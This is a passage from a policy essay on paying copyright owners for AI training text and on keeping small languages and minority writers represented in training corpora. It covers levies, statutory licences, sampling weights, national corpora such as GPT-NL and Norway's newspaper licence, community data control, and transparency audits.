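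Payments can also go to far more people than the corpus represents. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to poets and newspapers in small languages without changing the rules on training. Developers might never collect what the recipients write, or their filters might remove it. Owners who had opted out could receive grants while their work stayed out of the corpus.

Libraries are well placed to use the money to make more text available. Peukert cites estimates that about 13% of books still in copyright in the EU are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find, and that the share is as high as 95% for some newspapers from the early twentieth century. Clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning. A law that removed the need for clearance and paid libraries to scan could therefore add text that no voluntary licence would cover. But Open Future's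 proposal covers only publicly available works, so libraries would also need permission to put the scans online.

### Should owners keep the right to refuse?

Writers' organisations object most strongly to losing the right to say no. A novelist may not want a model to learn from their memoir about a dead child, whatever the payment. Publishers also need to be able to threaten refusal when they negotiate. European Business Magazine compares Mistral's offer to a compulsory purchase order, because creators would have to accept a payment they hadn't agreed to.

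Peukert replies that an owner who refuses doesn't consider the harm to others, including the bias that missing text can cause. This argument is reasonable for a large archive with no substitute, but less persuasive for one memoir, whose absence would hardly affect the model. The law could keep a right to refuse for personal or sensitive works and remove it for most news, though somebody would have to decide difficult cases.

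Open Future says that owners would keep control of their work because they could put it behind a paywall. That suits the Financial Times much better than a community newspaper that wants everyone in town to read it, since the newspaper could keep its text out of models only by shutting out some of its readers. The Cyril Shroff Centre warns that India's licence could lead more owners to restrict access. If enough of them did, a law meant to make more text available for training would reduce the supply and shrink the public web as well.

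### Would a mandatory licence break copyright treaties?

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows exceptions only if they pass a three-step test. They must be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal ways owners earn money from a work, and not unreasonably harm authors' legitimate interests.

According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, a broad statutory licence is unlikely to pass copyright's three-step test. A licence for almost any work that can be copied into a dataset is hard to describe as a special case. But many countries let people make private copies of a vast number of works, and those exceptions have survived, so breadth alone may not disqualify a licence. A single work also earns so little from training that a licence might not interfere much with its normal exploitation. Interference is more likely if the licence also covers AI output, which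 can compete directly with the original.

Fair payment helps with the third step, but according to the analysis, removing every possibility of refusal may be disproportionate whatever the price. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting the licence to copying for training. The developer would then still face lawsuits over memorised passages, so the licence it pays for would provide less legal certainty.

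Charging for access to the European market doesn't entirely avoid the treaty problem. A levy alone might not need a copyright exception, but Open Future's version also stops owners from opting out, so it is much closer to a statutory licence. Its provision for paywalled work would help in a legal challenge.

### Foreign and unknown authors

A European fund would collect money from companies whose models were trained on the work of writers all over the world. The Berne Convention generally requires countries to give foreign authors the same rights as their own authors, though lawyers dispute how far this applies to levies. Collecting societies can send money to their counterparts abroad, but many countries have no society for text. A writer in one of those countries might have to register in Europe, possibly in a foreign language, to receive a small payment.

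Unknown authors are harder to pay because nobody can contact them. Legislators could require these authors' money to be held for a fixed period, with part of it spent on finding them and the rest given to libraries or grants for new writing. This would at least avoid the conflict of interest in the original Google Books settlement. But EU law may limit such spending. In a 2013 case about levies for private copying, the Court of Justice allowed a collecting society to spend half the levy money on social and cultural institutions, provided that those institutions actually benefited the people entitled to compensation and did not discriminate. It is unclear whether paying a museum to maintain its website would qualify.

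### What would it cost small developers?

Developers can benefit from a compulsory scheme because one payment would replace thousands of negotiations, and a publisher couldn't shut them out by signing an exclusive deal with a competitor. A university project that now has to remove newspapers' text could train on any that was openly available. Under Open Future's proposal, research and the release of open-source models would cost nothing until somebody sold access to them.

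A percentage of revenue is also easier for a small company to pay than a large upfront fee, as the Copyright Office observes. At 1.5%, a start-up with €2 million in revenue would owe €30,000. At the 49% implied by Peukert's simulation, it would owe almost €1 million. Even a low rate can hurt a company that is losing money, and the Cyril Shroff Centre criticises India's proposal for not exempting companies with revenue below a set minimum. Legislators could easily add such an exemption, and it might reduce the levy's income only slightly, since a few large companies would pay most of the levy.

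Some industry advisers oppose the whole approach. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* argues that Europe should keep its current exception and opt-outs, and let voluntary deals develop where they add value. That would cost developers the least but do nothing for small owners who want to be paid.

### Where the proposals stand

In November 2026, the European Commission was still consulting on copyright reform and had not proposed a levy or a statutory licence. It wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to get copyrighted content. Open Future designed its proposal around those aims and submitted it to the consultation.

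The European Parliament has favoured voluntary collective licences. Its March 2026 resolution also asked for full transparency about training data, and for courts to presume that companies failing to provide it had infringed copyright. The presumption would make it riskier for developers to withhold this information and could push them towards licences, but it would mainly help copyright owners who could afford to sue.

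A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, would go further in owners' favour. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026) sets out its draft resolution, which asks governments to state that text mining exceptions do not cover AI training. If negotiations over payment failed, either side could demand final-offer arbitration, in which each names a price and the arbitrator must choose one. This discourages extreme demands, but an individual writer would still need a society to take the case.

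In December 2024, the British government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out as its preferred option. Writers and musicians campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The University of Southampton's *Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* has since proposed a much more interventionist plan. Companies could train under a compulsory licence, but they would have to pay into a trust, disclose their training data and accept audits before they could sell AI in Britain. The government hasn't adopted the plan, and the law on training hasn't changed.

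## Which rules for licences and corpora keep smaller voices in?

A law can make every text in a country available for training and still leave a small language almost absent from the models, because developers choose what to collect and how heavily to sample it. Under any copyright law, collecting societies can change some of these choices through their licence terms, developers through their sampling weights, and public bodies by paying to scan text that nobody else would.

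### Terms that help small owners

Open membership would spare writers the problem that songwriters had under ASCAP's five-song rule. A text society could admit anyone who has published anything, in print or online, much as RSL lets any website join for free. But open membership isn't enough if the buyer wants only big collections. The developers of GPT-NL, the Dutch language model, plan to gather more text for a second version. In *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report from TNO, the research institute that leads the project, they invite people with a large dataset to get in touch, an invitation that the editor of a village newspaper might reasonably ignore.

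Members also need votes, since whoever controls a society's board chooses its distribution rule. EU law already requires societies to represent different categories of members in a fair and balanced way. GPT-NL offers its data suppliers seats on a Content Board. The Dutch national library (KB) has had a seat since 2024 and says it gained a say in the model's future in return for out-of-copyright text. But a freelance journalist whose articles come from a publisher's archive is not a supplier and has no obvious route to a seat. Speakers of a small language could get a seat and still lose every vote, so a guaranteed minimum share of the money would probably protect them better.

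Non-exclusive rights stop a rich developer from shutting others out of an archive. Norway's National Library accepted such terms in December 2025, when it licensed newspaper text from the collecting society Kopinor. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library can't pass the text to other developers, but it will help deliver the files to a developer that gets the owners' permission, subject to a further agreement. The American CCC licence provides no files, so this help could matter a lot to a small developer that can't scan newspapers itself.

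Small developers also need the same terms as large ones. ASCAP's 1941 decree required it to treat similar customers alike, and European collecting societies must base their licensing terms on objective and non-discriminatory criteria. GPT-NL applies the same principle to its suppliers, with uniform rules published on its website. Vincent, a computer scientist who supports collective bargaining about data, recommends standard contract templates, which would save both sides legal fees. Vincent also warns that when one group shares text freely, it can weaken another group's bargaining position and may mostly benefit the companies with the most computing power. If a government releases millions of pages of council minutes, for example, a developer has less need to pay the local newspaper that reports on the council.

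None of these terms helps a group whose writing exists only on paper. Scanning that writing can take a lot of work. Norwegians have published close to 700,000 books in 500 years, according to Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement*. The National Library of Norway has more than 150 staff in digitisation, compared with five data scientists and researchers in its AI lab, according to a presentation about the library's AI work (Brygfjeld, 2025).

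A collecting society could pay for some scanning out of its fees. Many European music societies already set aside up to 10% of their income for social and cultural purposes. If a society that collects $50 million a year spent 5% of it on neglected text, and scanning and correcting cost 20 cents a page, the $2.5 million would cover 12.5 million pages. At 400 words a page, that is about 6.5 billion tokens, more than the floor of 5 billion in the earlier example of three language groups. But many small languages have never had that many printed pages, and their speakers would gain more if the society paid people to write, or to record and transcribe speech.

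### Giving a small source more weight

Developers can raise a small source's share without finding any new text. The usual method, temperature sampling, replaces each source's size with a power of its size:

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

As before, n_i is a source's token count and p_i is its share of training. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 each source gets a share proportional to its size, and at α = 0 all sources get equal shares. Many papers give the temperature τ = 1/α instead.

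The next table applies the formula to a large source of 1,000 units and a small one of 10, with a training budget of 1,010 units.

| α | Small source's share | Passes through the small source | Passes through the large source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20.3 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50.5 | 0.5 |

At α = 0.3, the small source has 20 times its original share, but the model trains on the same 10 units 20 times, and about a fifth of the large source goes unused.

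Developers often choose a milder setting. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a model for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia. Sampling in proportion to size would have made 94.3% of the text English. The researchers set τ to 1.21 (an α of about 0.83), which reduced English to 89.7% and raised the combined share of the other ten languages from 5.7% to 10.3%. They chose this setting to match the share of English in the training data for Meta's Llama 2, rather than basing it on the region's population.

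The result also depends on what counts as one source. If the owner of the large archive split it into two halves and the developer treated them as separate sources, then at α = 0.3 their combined share would rise from 80% to 87%, and the small source's share would fall from 20% to 13%. Applying the formula to publishers would therefore favour those with many separately named titles. Applying it to languages avoids this but ignores who wrote the text in each language. Bible translations and Wikipedia articles make up most of the online text in many of the smallest languages, and a higher weight repeats those texts more often in training without adding anything about the speakers' lives.

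### When repetition stops helping

An older estimate of the value of repetition assumed that each pass through a text is worth a fixed fraction δ of the previous pass. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains that, under this rule, endless repetition of n tokens is worth n / (1 − δ) fresh tokens. If δ is 0.8, a billion tokens can never be worth more than 5 billion, but extra passes do no harm. In the paper's experiments, however, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, began to rise after too many passes.

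The most detailed recent measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They compared models that repeated a text with models of the same size that read fresh text once. The value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of different tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. A model with 59 million parameters that read a billion tokens four times had an η of 0.81. The 3 billion repeated tokens were worth about 2.4 billion fresh ones. For a model with a billion parameters, η was only 0.59.

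A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text in all their tests. After that the value fell, and they estimate that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

passes, where N is the number of parameters. That works out at 4 passes for a model trained on 5 tokens per parameter, 8 for one trained on 100 and 11 for one trained on 300.

Larger models can train on a fixed archive fewer times before the repetition hurts their performance. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise found that repetition does more harm in larger models and with smaller amounts of text, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that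 small datasets can usefully be repeated fewer times. This puts small languages at a disadvantage, because their archives grow slowly while models get bigger.

But most of these experiments repeated the whole corpus, whereas a small language is usually a tiny part of a mixture. Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of a corpus did about a quarter of the harm their main formula predicted. Fresh text was still better in every case, but small languages often have no more of it. Developers must then either repeat the text they have or use it once, and a few extra passes will usually help. None of these studies establishes how many times a real small language's text can be repeated without harm in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

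Developers can get more out of the same text by spacing out the repeats. When Chai and Xiong trained models on each piece of text several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the repeats were far apart, which is a very large difference. *mmBERT* (2025) describes another approach, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3 during training while adding smaller languages. Because the model had already learned from larger languages, it needed fewer passes through the smaller ones.

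A simple safeguard is to cap the number of passes. With a cap of four, the 10-unit source in the table would get 40 units of training, or about 4% of the total. To reach 20% within the cap, it would need about 50 units of text, five times what it has.

### The cost to larger languages

The more training tokens a developer gives one language, the fewer are left for the others. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a paper on a small multilingual model, reports that lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3, which gives small languages more weight, improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 3.55 to 3.22 in the low-resource language. Perplexity worsened from 7.47 to 8.42 in one of the large languages. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they decided against giving the small ones extra weight.

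*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project covering more than 1,600 languages, had the opposite priority. Error rates for low-resource languages were lowest when every language and collection had an equal chance of selection, and by far the highest without rebalancing. Transcribing speech is a different task from writing text, so the best α may differ too. But the choice in both projects also depended on whose errors the developers most wanted to reduce.

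Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much languages compete. In one experiment, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, either in proportion to the available text or with an α of about 0.3. Adding languages in proportion to their available text did almost no harm. With the lower α, the models predicted text in the larger languages somewhat worse as the number of languages grew. The researchers blame this partly on noisy text in the smallest languages.

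English test scores were also lower with the lower α, at 42% to 44% instead of 49% to 50%, although the models were trained on the same amount of English. Foroutan and colleagues think that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which had less training text at the lower α. That can't be the whole explanation, because with 25 languages the lower-α model predicted English text very slightly better but still scored seven points worse on the tests.

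In another of their experiments, which fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, models began to predict other languages less well once English took up about half of it. But when the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the corpus without making those predictions worse. The amount of text in a language therefore seems to matter more than its percentage, which favours requiring a minimum number of tokens per language over a mix that mirrors the population. These results are averages over many languages, though, and could hide losses in the smallest. Foroutan and colleagues advise developers to focus on collecting and cleaning more text in small languages instead of on elaborate balancing.

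### National corpora in the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland

GPT-NL's developers use only text that is free of restrictions or that they have permission to use. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public part of the training corpus has 36 billion Dutch tokens, and that agreements with news publishers and other partners add about 25 billion. The news agreement covers more than 30 national and regional titles. TNO expected it to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). The agreement also supplies recent information, and the public part has little of that.

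The public part shows how a careful licensing policy can narrow the range of voices. It contains almost nothing by ordinary Dutch people who write online. Municipal council documents supply 39% of its Dutch tokens, and other government papers, court rulings and parliamentary records bring the total to about 63%. Another 17% comes from YouTube transcripts machine-translated from English and Spanish, which don't record what Dutch speakers said. Web pages with a suitable open licence supply about 0.1%. The team left out Wikipedia because its licence might require them to share the model on the same terms, and Reddit because of the offensive opinions there.

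Software that detects languages can rate dialect as less Dutch and remove it, so the team looked at examples from each collection and adjusted the filters by hand to keep dialect in. They also wanted the model to learn Frisian, spoken in the north of the Netherlands, but their list of sources gives no figure for it.

Publishers receive a share of later income but no money in advance. If a publisher wants to leave, the developers can't remove its articles from the finished model. They will either try to keep its content out of the model's answers or continue paying until a new version replaces the model. This exit clause is more honest than a promise of deletion, and other societies could copy it.

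GPT-NL's results so far are poor. In *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future compares it with the smaller of two Swiss Apertus models. Apertus did better on all four Dutch tests, although its developers had not aimed it specifically at Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL barely beat guessing. Keller, who favours a levy, accepts that this wasn't a controlled experiment, since Apertus had more text and differed in other ways. The scores also predate GPT-NL's final training. Van Oort and colleagues intended the model to work with documents that users supply, not to store knowledge, so the factual test is not the fairest one. But GPT-NL also scored at the bottom of the scale on summarising, which is one of its intended uses.

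Norway's National Library pays Kopinor in advance for the right to train models on newspaper text that is more than a year old and give the models away. The fee is 45 million kroner a year (roughly $4.5 million) and rises with inflation. Kopinor signed for 23 associations, including the journalists' union. If Norway's intellectual property office approves, the agreement will also cover copyright owners whom Kopinor doesn't represent. Owners can withdraw their work from future training, and every three months they can list individual articles for removal, for instance because of defamation.

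The National Library of Norway explains that, without a separate agreement, nobody may use the models to recreate the training text or to run a service that mainly replaces access to the newspapers. Because of these limits, the library doesn't call the licence open source.

The agreement is unusual because it covers representativeness. The library's precondition is that the text left after withdrawals stays representative in volume, language, genre and period. If it doesn't, the library can end the agreement or renegotiate the price. Owners therefore have a reason to consider the effect of leaving, but the agreement contains no numerical thresholds, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether a corpus without one Sámi newspaper was still representative. The library also decides which publications to use in each model, so owners could be paid for text that has no effect on a model.

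The agreement does not cover magazines, the specialist press or books, although non-fiction books also improved the Norwegian models that de la Rosa and colleagues tested. The library has already scanned those books but lacks permission to train its public models on them.

Apertus relies on the EU-style copyright exception for text mining instead of licences. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and roughly 40% of the text was not English. They pay owners nothing but remove the sites of those who refuse. The corpus therefore includes far more kinds of writer than GPT-NL's, many of whom don't know their work was used. Most of the 1,800 languages can have only a little text each, so their inclusion is weak evidence that the model can use them.

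Heritage collections can add text that neither crawlers nor publishers supply. Langlais and colleagues compared their open corpus with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped. But van Oort and colleagues note that the corpus's 8 billion Dutch tokens are mostly about 140 years old, because newer books and newspapers are still in copyright. A public body that wants present-day minority voices will therefore usually need to license text as well as scan it.

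### Communities that keep control

Some communities would rather control their language data than see it in as many models as possible. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public to read sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recognition system for Māori that gets about 92% of words right. Te Hiku turned down companies that wanted the recordings. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), treats Te Hiku as the data's guardian and not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and the use should benefit Māori people.

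South African researchers introduced a more commercial version, the Esethu framework, in 2025. They tested it on a small collection of isiXhosa speech, with details of each speaker's background. Outside companies are meant to pay for commercial use, with the money funding more recordings, while African developers get easier terms. The collection improved speech recognition, but it is too early to say whether the fees will fund many more recordings.

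Both cases concern speech, where a community can create the data itself and decide who gets a copy. Communities have much less control over text or recordings that are already online. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech system on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web, over four times as much as Te Hiku had collected, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked for permission.

| Project | Main text or speech | What owners get | Who is missing |
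|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | 61 billion Dutch tokens, with English and code | half of net licence income; optional board seat | most people who write online |
| National Library of Norway | newspapers over a year old | 45 million kroner a year, through Kopinor | authors of books and magazines |
| Apertus | 15 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages | no payment; removal on request by robots.txt | sites that refuse |
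| Te Hiku Media | over 300 hours of Māori speech | community control over each use | developers whose requests it refuses |
| Esethu | a small isiXhosa speech collection | fees for further recordings | speakers of languages without such a project |

A corpus rule that treats every missing language as a fault to correct would be a mistake for some communities, because wider coverage could harm them or let others profit from their language. People whom a government once punished for speaking their language may not want a foreign company to sell it back to their children. Ceremonial knowledge may be open to only some members of a community, and a chatbot can't be trusted to keep it from the rest. A government can also monitor a minority's conversations more cheaply once software can process the minority's language.

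A refusal also disadvantages speakers who want to use a chatbot in their own language, and it is often unclear who can speak for them. A broadcaster, a tribal council and a group of teenagers may disagree about whether to refuse. Control over particular collections seems easier to justify than control over a whole language, because no organisation has a good claim to stop individual speakers from licensing their own writing. Developers could ask the holders of a collection for permission and use speakers' own text when they offer it.

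### What an outsider would need to see

A developer risks little by calling its corpus representative, because outsiders rarely have the figures to check the claim. They would need a list of sources, the number of tokens from each after filtering, the sampling weights and a stated target. The first three give each source's share of training, and comparing that share with the target shows whether it is too low.

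One way to compare the actual shares p_i with the target shares t_i is to add up the differences:

d = ½ Σ_i |p_i − t_i|

In the invented country with three language groups, the groups' shares of the text as written are 97%, 2.98% and 0.02%. Their shares of the population are 80%, 19.9% and 0.1%, so d is 17.00 percentage points. If the developer deletes all of group C's text, d rises only to 17.02, and an auditor looking only at d would hardly notice that a language had disappeared. The ratio p_i / t_i for each group shows the loss more clearly, because C's falls from 0.2 to zero. An audit should report every group separately, along with the number of distinct tokens, so that readers can tell new text from repeats.

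Some public projects come close to this. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, research centres and companies, has just released Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters. The group published the training code, settings and logs, along with the text from the first and largest phase of training, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). About 80% of the 10 trillion tokens were English, mathematics and code. The other 20% covered 34 languages, an average of nearly 60 billion tokens each. The group has yet to publish the text from the last phase, which outsiders will need because text used late in training can have an unusually large effect.

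Licensed text is harder to make public. GPT-NL's developers publish the public part of their corpus but only describe the rest. Van Oort and colleagues explain that riskier collections get less weight, but they don't list the weights. Norway's library can't release the newspaper text, though it is to give Kopinor information about the contents so that Kopinor can divide the money. A licence could require every developer to publish token counts and weights by language, region and type of source without revealing any articles. Companies may object that competitors would learn how they mix their training data, but broad categories would reveal fairly little, and an independent auditor could check the details in confidence.

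The EU requires much less. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. They only have to report the amount of text as one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must name the largest public datasets and describe the languages in general terms. They must also say whether they have licensed text from rightsholders, but not from whom. They don't have to give sampling weights or a target.

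Developers must also list the sites they crawled, but only the top 10% by the amount of content taken, and small companies can list fewer. The list is enough to confirm that a national newspaper is in the corpus. A small community site will usually be in the other 90%, so its owner can't tell whether a model was trained on it or whether the developer respected a request not to crawl it.
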